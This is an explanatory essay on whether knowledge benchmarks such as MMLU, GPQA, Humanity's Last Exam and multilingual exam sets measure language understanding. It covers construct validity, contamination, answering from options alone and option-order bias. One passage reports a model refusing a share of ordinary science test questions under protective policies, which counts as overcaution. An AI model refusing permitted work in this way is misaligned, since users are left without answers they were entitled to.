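# Do high benchmark scores show that language models understand language? The construct validity of knowledge benchmarks

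## What is a knowledge benchmark, and what would make it a valid test?

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots run on such models. Researchers and companies compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Knowledge benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions whose answers depend largely on facts from school, university or professional subjects.

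The best-known knowledge benchmark is Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU). Its questions cover law, anatomy, economics and dozens of other subjects, so a high score is fair evidence that a model has learned a good deal about those subjects. Language understanding, which the benchmark is named for, is a different ability, and researchers disagree about whether the test measures it too.

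### How MMLU works

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, presented 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. University students gathered them by hand from free sources online, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. Every question has four options, of which one is correct. An invented example shows the form:

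> Which settlement ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648?
> (A) The Treaty of Utrecht
> (B) The Peace of Westphalia
> (C) The Treaty of Tordesillas
> (D) The Congress of Vienna

The answer is B. A fluent English speaker who never studied European history would have to guess, while a German historian with weak English might recognize the right name.

In the original procedure, the tester gives the model a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject, up to five solved examples, and then the new question followed by the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the tester takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D is most probable as the model's answer. In many later evaluations, the model writes out its reasoning first, and the tester then extracts the letter from the text. Either way, the score is accuracy, the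 percentage of questions answered correctly.

Blind guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, but this can be corrected for. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its expected accuracy is *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which rearranges to *k* = (*p* − 0.25)/0.75. An accuracy of 90% therefore means the model knows about 87% of the answers (0.65/0.75). The correction is larger at lower scores. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model when MMLU came out, scored 43.9%, which corrects to about 25%. The formula assumes that guesses are blind. A test-taker who can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, and the formula then counts some of those lucky guesses as knowledge.

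For comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues report that people without special training, recruited as crowd workers, got 34.5% right, and they estimate that experts would get about 89.8%. No group of experts took the whole test. The estimate combines the results of exam-takers at the 95th percentile with educated guesses for subjects where no such results existed.

### Harder successors and current scores

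MMLU scores rose quickly, with GPT-4 reaching 86.4% in March 2023 and the leading models passing 90% by early 2025. Researchers call a test saturated when the best scores cluster near the maximum, because it then barely distinguishes between strong models. Errors in the questions make this worse by lowering the highest score a model can reach with correct answers. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had experts review the MMLU questions they wanted to reuse in *MMLU-Pro*, and the experts found 350 with a wrong answer marked as correct.

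Three successors to MMLU matter most here. MMLU-Pro drops the MMLU questions that small models answered easily, adds harder science problems and offers up to ten options per question. GPQA consists of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer with a web search, and most evaluators use its hardest 198, known as GPQA Diamond. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts and rejected any that leading models could already answer.

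| Test | Questions | Format | Best score in its early results | Best recent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15,908 | four options | 48.9% (UnifiedQA) | over 90% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | up to ten options | 72.6% (GPT-4o) | 92.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | four options | 39% (GPT-4) | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | mostly short exact answers | 13.4% (o3-mini, text questions only) | 61.4% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

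The recent MMLU-Pro figure comes from Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026), a results page last updated on September 1. The figures for the two harder tests come from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* and *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*. Both companies run the tests themselves instead of relying on developers' reports. They rank different models first on GPQA Diamond, but their top scores are within a percentage point of each other. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, at 95.45%.

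Testers have started to stop using older benchmarks. Vals AI no longer runs MMLU-Pro or GPQA Diamond on new models, and Artificial Analysis removed MMLU-Pro from its combined index of model ability, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The article mentions contamination as one possible reason for models' high scores. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, which allows the model to reproduce an answer it has already seen.

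Comparisons with human scores also need care. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts with or working toward a doctorate in the field scored 65% on GPQA, while skilled people from other fields scored 34% after more than half an hour each with web access. The gap between models and experts on the 198 Diamond questions must be smaller than a comparison of 96% with 65% suggests, because the 65% is for the full set of 448 questions, and a question entered the Diamond subset only if both of its expert checkers had answered it correctly.

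The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam were also low partly because of how the exam was built. Contributors logged over 70,000 attempts to stump the models, and about 13,000 questions that the models failed went on to human review. A model that had just failed a question during this filtering would naturally do badly on it afterward, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. The later rise from 13.4% to 61.4% is still a large gain on difficult material. Phan and colleagues say a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a model could do independent research.

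### How "language understanding" came into the name

The phrase "language understanding" was used in benchmark names before MMLU. In 2018, researchers released GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, which combined results on nine English tasks into one score. In one kind of task, the model judged whether a review was favorable. In another, textual entailment, it judged whether one sentence follows from another, as "the shop was shut at three" follows from "the shop closed at noon and stayed closed all day". These tasks require very little knowledge beyond what is in the text.

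Models passed the human score on GLUE within a year. SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with harder tasks of a similar sort, and models matched the human score on it about a year later. Hendrycks and colleagues thought models were still well below people at language understanding as a whole, so they concluded that the tests missed important parts of it. They wrote that GLUE and SuperGLUE measured linguistic skill more than overall understanding. For their own benchmark, they chose a broad range of subjects that go "far beyond linguistic understanding" and described their target as the understanding of real-world text of any kind.

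Benchmarks kept the word "understanding" in their names while their content changed from relations between sentences to university subjects. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 283 benchmarks in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* and put tests of "linguistic core" and tests of knowledge in separate categories. Their table of linguistic tests includes GLUE and SuperGLUE but not MMLU.

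The reasoning that led to MMLU also applies to MMLU. If near-human scores on GLUE were a reason to doubt GLUE, then scores above 90% on MMLU have two possible explanations. Either the leading models understand language about as well as an expert does, or MMLU also leaves out something that matters. The scores alone are not enough to determine which is true.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They cannot observe intelligence, anxiety or reading ability directly, so they infer them from test results. Such an ability or trait is called a construct. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* set out a way to check that a test captures the construct. The tester first states what the construct is and how it should relate to other things, then devises a measurement, then finds out whether the measurements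 behave as the theory predicts. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct the test is meant to measure. Later theorists have disputed how broad the concept should be, but they have kept this core idea.

Validity in this sense belongs to a claim that someone draws from a score. MMLU scores could support claims about medical knowledge very well and claims about grammar hardly at all. Consistent scores are not enough to make a claim valid, because a test can be wrong in the same way each time, like a bathroom scale that adds two kilos every morning.

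A test can fail by leaving out part of the ability it is meant to measure, a fault called construct underrepresentation. A driving test with only written questions about road signs would have this fault, because someone who had never steered a car could pass it. MMLU may have the same fault, because a model that answers with a single letter never has to write a sentence, make a verb agree with its subject or hold a conversation.

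Scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, which is called construct-irrelevant variance. Around the time of the First World War, examiners in the United States trying to measure intelligence asked which city the Dodgers baseball team played in. Recent immigrants tended to get it wrong. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould later pointed out that the question measured how long someone had lived in America.

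A language model's benchmark score can change while its knowledge stays the same. When Wang and colleagues put the same questions to models under 24 differently worded prompts, scores shifted by 4% to 5% on MMLU and by about 2% on MMLU-Pro. Refusals can also change a score. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 declined to answer some test questions under its developer's protective policies, including 9% of Humanity's Last Exam. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model ranked at or near the top when another Anthropic model answered the refused questions, but well below that when testers scored refusals as failures. That drop reveals little about how much science Claude Fable 5 has absorbed, although it might matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to use the model in a laboratory.

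Testers look for such faults by comparing scores on different tests. For example, a class of children might do a dictation one day and correct a page of misspelled words the next. If both exercises measure spelling, the children who do well on one should mostly do well on the other. This agreement is called convergent validity. If the children also take an arithmetic test, the spelling scores should agree more closely with each other than either does with the arithmetic scores, which is called discriminant validity. If all three tests rank the children in the same order, the spelling exercises may be measuring something broader, such as attentiveness or the quality of earlier schooling. Likewise, when models are tested, scores on two good tests of English grammar should agree more with each other than either does with scores on MMLU.

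### What "language understanding" can mean

We can't check a benchmark's validity until we define the construct it is meant to measure, and "language understanding" covers several abilities. In 2024, Kyle Mahowald and colleagues drew a useful distinction between formal and functional linguistic competence. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) describes this distinction in detail.

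Formal competence is command of a language's rules. It covers which sounds can form a word, how words take their endings, how sentences are built and which words can go where. A person uses it when they write "the keys on the cabinet are rusty" and reject "the keys on the cabinet is rusty". These sentences are a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one grammatical respect and only one is acceptable.

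Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things. It draws on reasoning, a sense of what other people think and intend, the ability to keep track of who did what in a story, and knowledge of the world. Mahowald and colleagues place factual knowledge under functional competence, so by their division a knowledge benchmark mainly tests functional competence. A model needs some formal competence to make sense of the questions, but the score does not show how much.

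The division between formal and functional language use started as a claim about the human brain. Much research suggests that the regions that respond to well-formed sentences show little activity when people do mathematics or work out what someone else is thinking. Some neuroscientists object that this work relies too heavily on one kind of brain scan, and others doubt that the two uses can be separated at all.

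Hanna and colleagues looked for a similar separation inside five language models, using five formal tasks and five functional ones. For each task in each model, they searched for the circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task with everything else disabled. Circuits for formal tasks shared few components with circuits for functional tasks. But the formal-task circuits also shared few components with one another, which counts against a single grammar module. A second measure gave more support for the separation, because a circuit from one formal task did other formal tasks better than functional ones.

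This moderately supports testing grammar and knowledge separately. It also hints that formal competence may consist of several skills, in which case a model could be good at grammatical agreement and weak at something else. The terms remain useful for describing behavior even if the model's inner workings don't divide as neatly.

Mahowald and colleagues judge language models to be strong in formal competence and markedly weaker in functional competence, producing fluent sentences but unreliable facts. This is the opposite of the suspicion that models with excellent exam results might be weak at grammar. Hanna and colleagues accept the general picture but note that recent training methods have improved reasoning a good deal.

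"Understanding" can also mean a grasp of concepts, which is perhaps the sense most people have in mind. It overlaps with functional competence, but it concerns whether someone who can state an idea can also apply it. Hendrycks and colleagues gave an example in 2020. GPT-3 correctly completed a sentence listing the order of arithmetic operations, parentheses first, but continued "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Current models do not make such mistakes on sums this easy, but the example shows that a model can state a rule correctly and still fail to apply it. A test of the rule alone would have missed the problem.

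A model may therefore know many facts, write grammatical English and understand what its sentences are about, or it may do only some of these. Educated adults can usually do all three, so we don't test a newly qualified doctor's grammar. With models, we have to find out how far one ability comes with the others.

### How people read the scores

An average score on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues does not show how much a model's success depends on careful reading, because the questions vary so much. The test was offered as a way of evaluating "the breadth and depth of a model's academic and professional understanding", and some people take high scores as good evidence of understanding. Many of the questions do require careful reading. One legal question describes a salesman who ignores a no-trespassing sign and is hurt by an explosive charge buried in the driveway, and the answer options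 differ in what the homeowner intended or feared. It is hard to see how a model could answer hundreds of such questions correctly without making some sense of the sentences. But plenty of other questions are closer to the Westphalia example, and the average combines both kinds.

A more cautious reading is that the scores show knowledge and leave command of language largely untested. Wang and colleagues call MMLU "mostly knowledge-driven". They found that writing out the reasoning before answering raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro by 19%, while on MMLU models did better when they answered straight away. This difference is consistent with MMLU mostly testing recall. On this reading, MMLU is a poor test of command of language, so its results don't show that the models are bad at grammar.

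Others think that exams designed for people are not valid tests of machines. In 2024, the science journalist Ananya gathered several researchers' opinions in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned that a model that beats humans on a benchmark named after an ability does not necessarily beat them at the ability itself. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle explained why the two might differ. She argued that a person has to understand a subject to write correctly about it, but in a study she co-wrote, GPT-4 and other models often failed to answer questions about AI-generated text. Those models are now old, and newer ones may not fail in this way, but her argument against inferring understanding from correct writing does not depend on those failures. An exam is evidence of a person's ability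 partly because of other things examiners can assume about people, and much of that has yet to be established for models.

The most skeptical position is that we can't reach a verdict until someone has validated the tests. Yanai Elazar, also at the Allen Institute, told Ananya that a good result on a dataset shows only good performance on that dataset. Taken literally, this is too strict, because some of a model's performance on MMLU likely carries over to other questions about law or medicine. It is easier to defend as a rule that anyone who draws a broader conclusion from a score has the burden of proving it. That rule also applies to people who think that models understand nothing, since a low score on an unvalidated grammar test would prove as little as a high score on an unvalidated test of understanding.

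## Which abilities do knowledge benchmarks measure?

A model needs several abilities to answer an exam question, but the score records only whether it gave the right letter. An invented physics question shows what goes into one answer:

> A stone falls from a bridge and hits the water two seconds later. Ignoring air resistance, roughly how high is the bridge?
> (A) 10 meters
> (B) 20 meters
> (C) 40 meters
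> (D) 80 meters

The model has to read the question and work out that it asks for a height. It then has to recall that an object falls about 4.9t² meters in t seconds, and reason from that fact to get 4.9 × 2² = 19.6 meters. Finally, it has to choose the closest option, B, and give the letter in a form that the scoring program recognizes. The mix of abilities varies by question. The Westphalia question, for example, needs almost no reasoning.

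### How a ranking can hide an ability

Suppose a model reads a share *r* of the questions correctly. It recalls the necessary facts for a share *f* of those questions, reasons correctly through a share *s* of the ones that remain, and gives the right letter for a share *c* of the ones it reasons through correctly. Ignoring lucky guesses, its accuracy is *p* = *r* × *f* × *s* × *c*.

Suppose two models both read 99% of the questions correctly, reason correctly 95% of the time and never slip when choosing the letter. One recalls the facts for 90% of the questions it has read and the other for 75%, so they score about 85% and 71%. If both read only 80% of the questions correctly, their scores would fall to 68% and 57%, but the first model would still score 1.2 times as high as the second. Someone who sees only the ranking can tell which model knows more facts, but not how well either one reads.

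An ability affects the ranking only if the models differ in it, so what a benchmark measures depends partly on which models are tested. Similarly, a written math exam mostly ranks native speakers by math ability, but in a class with many recent immigrants it also ranks students by how well they know the language.

### Exams in many languages

Tests in other languages make this easier to see, because models read some languages much better than others. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) contains the MMLU questions in 41 languages besides English, translated by professionals, volunteers and software. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) avoids translation by using 197,243 questions from local exams in 52 countries and 44 languages, including school exams, medical licensing exams and driving tests. Its subtitle describes it as an evaluation of "multilingual language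 understanding", and developers report scores on such tests as evidence of their models' ability in other languages.

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that these scores mainly reflect factual recall. They tested three models of similar strength (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B), each in a "thinking" variant that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers and a variant that answers directly. They ranked the six variants by INCLUDE score and compared that ranking with two others.

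One comparison was with the English-language benchmark MMLU-Pro. The other was with LMArena, a website where people type a request, get replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which beating a strong opponent counts for more. Skorobogat and colleagues treat these ratings as the best available record of how well models serve users in different languages.

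They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and near 0 when they are unrelated. Rankings on INCLUDE correlated strongly with those on MMLU-Pro (0.83) but weakly and negatively with the user ratings (−0.26). Rankings on MT-AIME24, a translated math competition, correlated strongly with those on an English edition of the competition (0.94) but hardly at all with the user ratings (−0.09). Thinking variants did far better than their non-thinking counterparts on both INCLUDE and MT-AIME24, by more than 20 percentage points on the latter, yet users rated them about the same or lower.

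### What the models got wrong

Skorobogat and colleagues also sorted the errors of Qwen3-235B's thinking variant by hand. On INCLUDE, over 96% of its errors in Bengali and Chinese came from gaps in knowledge, and very few from misreading the question or the options. Across four other models they checked, factual errors made up 81% to 98% of errors, depending on the model and language, and misreadings rarely exceeded 10%. On the math test, the errors were mostly in logic or arithmetic.

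Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues reported similar results in the original INCLUDE paper. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 43.2% on Persian professional certification exams but over 66% on Persian geography and sociology. General trouble with Persian can't explain that gap, although certification exams may use harder vocabulary. History exams allow a closer comparison because some countries test their own history and general history separately. GPT-4o did better on the general exam in every language that had both, except Telugu. The researchers suggested that low scores might come from missing regional knowledge rather than general trouble with comprehension.

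The choice of facts tested can also change how models rank. Singh and colleagues had people review 2,850 of the English MMLU questions and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect, though only about 2% of those involved dialect. When they ranked 14 models on these questions alone, an average of 5.7 models per language changed places relative to the full sample, compared with 3.4 when they used only the remaining questions. Part of that difference may come from subject matter, because the culturally specific questions lean heavily toward the humanities.

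Many models write their reasoning in English even when the question and the final answer are in another language. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, did so on INCLUDE at least 91% of the time in every language tested. Skorobogat and colleagues conclude that the mistakes happen in English and therefore reveal little about the other language.

This argument is weaker than the error counts. According to the paper's appendix, the thinking variant of Qwen3-235B, whose errors the paper sorts, reasoned on INCLUDE entirely in the language of the question. And a model that does read a question in Bengali and then reasons sensibly about it in English must have understood the Bengali fairly well.

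### Translating there and back

As an alternative, Skorobogat and colleagues propose round-trip translation. A model translates an English passage into another language and then back into English. If the meaning has changed, at least one of the two translations contains an error. Nobody has to write a reference translation, and the judge only has to compare two English texts.

The Lost in Translation (LiT) benchmark has 200 passages, including research abstracts, slang and texts that depend on politeness or implied meaning. Each passage goes through eight chains of four languages. One chain runs from English through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani and back to English. Another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, grades the translations, deducting 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A translation passes if it scores at least 80 out of 100.

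To compare their results with LMArena, Skorobogat and colleagues used simpler round trips through one language at a time, in seven widely spoken languages such as French, Japanese and Russian. The resulting ranking of the six variants correlated at 0.94 with the user ratings.

The models' performance on the full chains varied widely across languages. On chains of languages with plenty of text online, Gemini-3-Flash passed 97% of the time and the non-thinking Qwen3-235B passed 68% of the time. On the African and South American chains, which include languages with much less text, Gemini-3-Flash fell to 59% and Qwen3-235B to 0.2%. Errors build up over five translations, so a failed chain doesn't show which language caused the failure. But drops this large are hard to attribute to missing facts, because the passage supplies the content.

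Round-trip translation also has a known weakness, which is that the judge never sees the text in the other language. A model could write Russian with the wrong case endings, guess the intended meaning when translating back, and return flawless English. Skorobogat and colleagues tested for such problems with 60 extra sentences full of idioms, ambiguous words and confusing syntax, and the models ranked almost the same as before (0.95). However, they scored these sentences by the same round-trip method, so the agreement shows that the method is consistent but not whether it catches bad grammar in the intermediate text. They also read some of the translations and found that stronger models often kept awkward phrasing instead of repairing it. This suggests that translating back would not hide some errors, but LiT tests whether meaning survives translation, so a model could still do well while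 making grammatical mistakes that don't affect the meaning.

### How much the correlations can show

Six variants are a very small sample. If *d* is the difference between a model's places in two rankings, Spearman's correlation for *n* models is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). With six models this becomes 1 − Σ*d*²/35. A correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only by a swap of two neighboring models. Only 6 of the 720 possible orderings match a given ranking at least that closely, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. About a third of random orderings would give a correlation of −0.26 or lower, so that result is no evidence that better INCLUDE scores go with lower user ratings.

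The six variants also form three closely related pairs, so the effective sample is even smaller. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they use the correlations, alongside the error counts, to show a contrast in direction.

A larger comparison gives a less dramatic picture. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, compared 30 models' benchmark rankings with their LMArena rankings in Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian. Every correlation they reported was positive:

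| Test | Main task | Correlation with user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM | school math problems | 0.71 to 0.86 |
| ARC | science questions | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| Global-MMLU | translated MMLU questions | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| MMLU, machine-translated | translated MMLU questions | 0.30 to 0.47 |
| XNLI | judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.23 to 0.59 |
| XQuAD | answering questions about a passage | 0.11 to 0.30 |

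CMMLU, a test made from real Chinese exams, had a correlation of 0.68 in Chinese, well above either translated version of MMLU. The higher figures overall may partly reflect the choice of models. Large models tend to beat small ones at almost everything, which raises all the correlations, and Skorobogat and colleagues chose models of similar strength to avoid this.

It is more puzzling that school math agrees with LMArena ratings better than the reading tests at the bottom of the table do. We would expect the opposite if the ratings mainly reflected command of a language. Wu and colleagues suspect that poor translation does more damage to tests that depend on fine points of language. Alternatively, the models may read about equally well, so that small and partly accidental differences decided their places on the reading tests.

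The votes probably also reflect many things besides language. People may prefer a reply because it is correct, well organized or pleasant to read. When Wu and colleagues sorted requests from LMArena and a similar collection, writing tasks made up 30% to 45% and math only 3% to 7%. A thinking variant that gains 20 points on competition math may therefore get few extra votes from that improvement. The low correlation between INCLUDE and LMArena could arise even if INCLUDE measured language well, because the two involve different tasks. Agreement with LMArena also can't establish that LiT measures language, since the votes reflect more than language. The hand-sorted errors are better evidence for Skorobogat and colleagues' conclusion, because they concern the benchmark itself and don't depend on what users like.

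### When reading does separate models

A more direct check is to give a model the same question in two languages. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) does this with over 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages, each paired with an English translation. If a model answers a question correctly in English but not in the original language, the error probably comes from weakness in that language rather than missing knowledge. Every question has four options, so some of these cases will be luck, but luck is less likely to explain a large gap in average accuracy.

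The gap between English and the original languages was large for many open-weight models, which anyone can download. On questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as math and physics questions, Llama 3.1-8B got 53.8% right in English and 37.5% in the original languages. The gap was nearly as large on these questions as on questions about local matters, so Romanou, Grandury and colleagues conclude that general difficulty with the language plays "a substantial role". Larger open-weight models got more of these questions right, but there was no reliable sign that the gap shrank as models grew, so more knowledge and better reasoning did not dependably come with better reading of the original languages.

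The strongest commercial models showed the opposite pattern. On questions about particular places, all four in the study did better in the original language, by 4.3 to 9.7 percentage points. They may recall a local fact more easily in the language people usually use to write about it. Poor translation is another possible cause, because GPT-5.5 translated the questions and nobody checked all the translations. A question about Yoruba spelling may also make little sense in English, and language and linguistics is the largest subject in the collection, with 28,000 questions.

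The paired questions also help identify missing knowledge. On 13.6% of the questions about fixed facts from particular places, the models as a group did no better than chance in either language. For Ghana and Nigeria, the share was 30% or more. Bad translations may explain some of these failures, but most seem to involve facts the models never learned.

Even the last step, giving the letter of the answer, can cause score differences between models. In the original INCLUDE tests, GPT-4o sometimes explained itself at length before answering, and a short output limit cut it off. Raising the limit from 50 to 512 tokens improved its score by 3.1 percentage points on average and by 17.2 in Uzbek, although its knowledge of Uzbek hadn't changed. Such differences are construct-irrelevant variance, and they could easily be mistaken for a weakness in the language.

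The claim that multilingual knowledge tests measure recall and not language is therefore too broad. It fits the differences among strong models in widely used languages fairly well. With weaker models or languages that have little text online, the tests also measure reading.

### The case that good scores require comprehension

The finding that strong models rarely misread questions can also support the conclusion that they understand language. Suppose a model gets 80% of the questions right and misreading causes 4% of its errors. Then misreading led to wrong answers on only 0.8% of all the questions. The model may have misread a few others and guessed correctly, but it still reads exam questions very well. In this case, reading ability has little effect on the ranking because the models are all good at it.

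None of the four shares in the formula for accuracy can be more than 1, so a model's accuracy can't be higher than the share of questions it reads correctly. A model that scores 90% on MMLU knows about 87% of the answers after the correction for blind guessing, so it must have read at least that share of the questions well enough to answer them. This assumes that it can't get the answers without reading the questions, for instance from patterns in the options.

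Some comprehension of written language is by far the simplest explanation for the models' scores. Changing one word in a question, such as "always" to "never", can change the right answer. The questions are also varied, so a single trick is unlikely to work across all the subjects of MMLU, let alone in 91 languages, where the four commercial models averaged between 70% and 80%.

It is harder to say how much comprehension exam questions require, because they contain many clues to their meaning. A model that ignored every verb ending and article could still get the bridge question right, even if it read only "stone fall bridge, hit water two second later, how high bridge". High scores are good evidence that a model can work out what a question means, but much weaker evidence that it has mastered the question's grammar.

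## How much of a score can a model earn without understanding the question?

If good scores require comprehension, a model must need the question to find the answer. Multiple-choice tests leave some doubt about this, because the right answer is always among the options and a lucky guess earns the same credit as knowing the answer.

A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest with accuracy *g* has an expected score of *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*. If it guesses blindly among four options, *g* is 25%, and a score of 85% means that it knows 80% of the answers. If it guesses right half the time, the same score means that it knows only 70%. The difference shrinks near the top of the scale, where a score of 95% means that the model knows 93% of the answers under the first assumption and 90% under the second.

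### Answering from the options alone

The simplest way to estimate *g* is to hide the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open-weight models only the answer options from MMLU and two other tests, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a description). In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the model beat the score from always picking the most common correct letter. Llama 2 got 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 percentage points above that baseline.

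Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations. To check for memorized answers, they kept the question but left the options blank or put the correct text beside all four letters, so that only a model that remembered the letter could do well. The models almost never beat the baseline. To check for telltale words in single options, such as "always", they had the models judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, which suggests that they were comparing options. For example, one even number among three odd ones might stand out.

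The third explanation was that the models worked out the missing question. Balepur and colleagues asked the models to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. The models did about as well on ARC and MMLU this way as when they answered directly from the options. The researchers examined 43 ARC cases in which Llama 2 had written an answerable question and picked the correct option. In 42% of these cases, its question meant the same as the original.

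Newer models can also answer correctly without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the test with 12 models, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. On MMLU, the six models with detailed results got between 39% and 49%, so the 50% in the example above is close to what a strong model can score.

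But inferring a question from its options is a skill that draws on the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. The 2025 study also examined the reasoning that models wrote before answering. When a model guessed at the missing MMLU question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the original 77% of the time, compared with 13% when it chose wrongly. Some models did use shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but on ARC these cues appeared more often with wrong answers than with right ones. When the models could see the question, they usually mentioned such cues only after solving it, as a check. Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, although the reasoning in this study passed several consistency tests.

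A model that reconstructs a question from its options and recalls the relevant fact would probably have answered the full question correctly too, so its success with the options alone partly reflects knowledge. The options should help less on questions where it lacks the fact. For a score of 85%, the true *k* therefore probably lies between 70% and 80%.

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) flagged a question only if strong models answered it correctly without seeing it and failed to reconstruct what it asked. In a sample of MMLU questions, 12% met both conditions. Ten models averaged 76% on the flagged questions and 80% on the others, so there is little sign that cues in the flagged questions raised the models' normal scores.

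Adding more answer options does not necessarily stop a model from scoring above chance without the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick correct answers from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not seen. It got 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing among ten options would earn 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and they evidently differ from the correct answers in ways a program can learn. Without this training, the same model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro, so a model won't necessarily use these differences on an ordinary test.

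### Favorite letters and the order of the options

A model that can't work out the answer may default to a particular letter. In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) gave five fairly small models a prompt with no question, in which every option was the word "choice". All five favored A. On real MMLU questions, GPT-2 got almost every question right when the answer was A and almost none right otherwise.

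A model can't earn much from this habit alone, because the correct answers are spread fairly evenly over the letters. Even D, the most common correct letter, is right only about 27% of the time in an average subject. But the habit can distort comparisons between models. Moore and colleagues therefore made four versions of MMLU, each with one letter that was never correct, and took a model's lowest result as its score. A model that picks A whenever it is unsure gets no lucky guesses in the version where A is never correct. Mistral fell from 39.3% on the ordinary test to 27.3%, while Llama 3 fell only from 57.4% to 56.0%.

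A multiple-choice score can also understate a model's knowledge if the model has trouble with the answer letters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) scored Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models on MMLU both by the letter they gave and by the answer text to which they assigned the highest probability. The version with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) got 26% by letter and 32% by text, while the version with 70 billion got 68% and 65%. The smaller model could identify some correct answers by their text but could not connect them to the right letters.

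Recent models are much steadier. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports on eight models that took 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, first with the options in their original order and then with them shuffled. None favored a particular position. Shuffling changed the results on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions for leading models and 25% to 30% for small ones, but gains and losses roughly canceled out. Reordering can't change a model's accuracy by more than the share of questions on which its answer changes, a limit that *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) sets out for rotated options. Shuffling could therefore have moved the leading models' scores by at most 6.2 percentage points.

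The order of the options still affects models' answers in harder conditions. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), shuffling 20 options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Rearranging only the options that the models had all but ruled out still changed 15.3% and 6.0%. Some leading models were also sensitive to option order on the medical tests in *Medmarks* (2026), including Grok 4 on a small set of questions. This instability makes a single score less reliable, but it doesn't consistently raise scores.

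### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination could raise scores much further, since a model that had memorized the whole answer key would get every question right. It is hard to tell how much contamination has occurred, because most developers don't publish their training data.

One way to check whether models could have seen the questions in training is to search for them on the web. *BenchMarker* (Balepur et al.) found 45% of its MMLU sample online in the same or nearly the same words. The ten models tested averaged 85% on those questions and 75% on the rest. If exposure caused the whole difference, it raised the overall score by four or five percentage points.

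That estimate is uncertain in both directions. The search missed some questions that people could find online, so the models may have seen part of the "clean" group too. But websites may tend to copy easier or more standard questions. The same models did slightly worse on SAT math questions that were online than on those that weren't.

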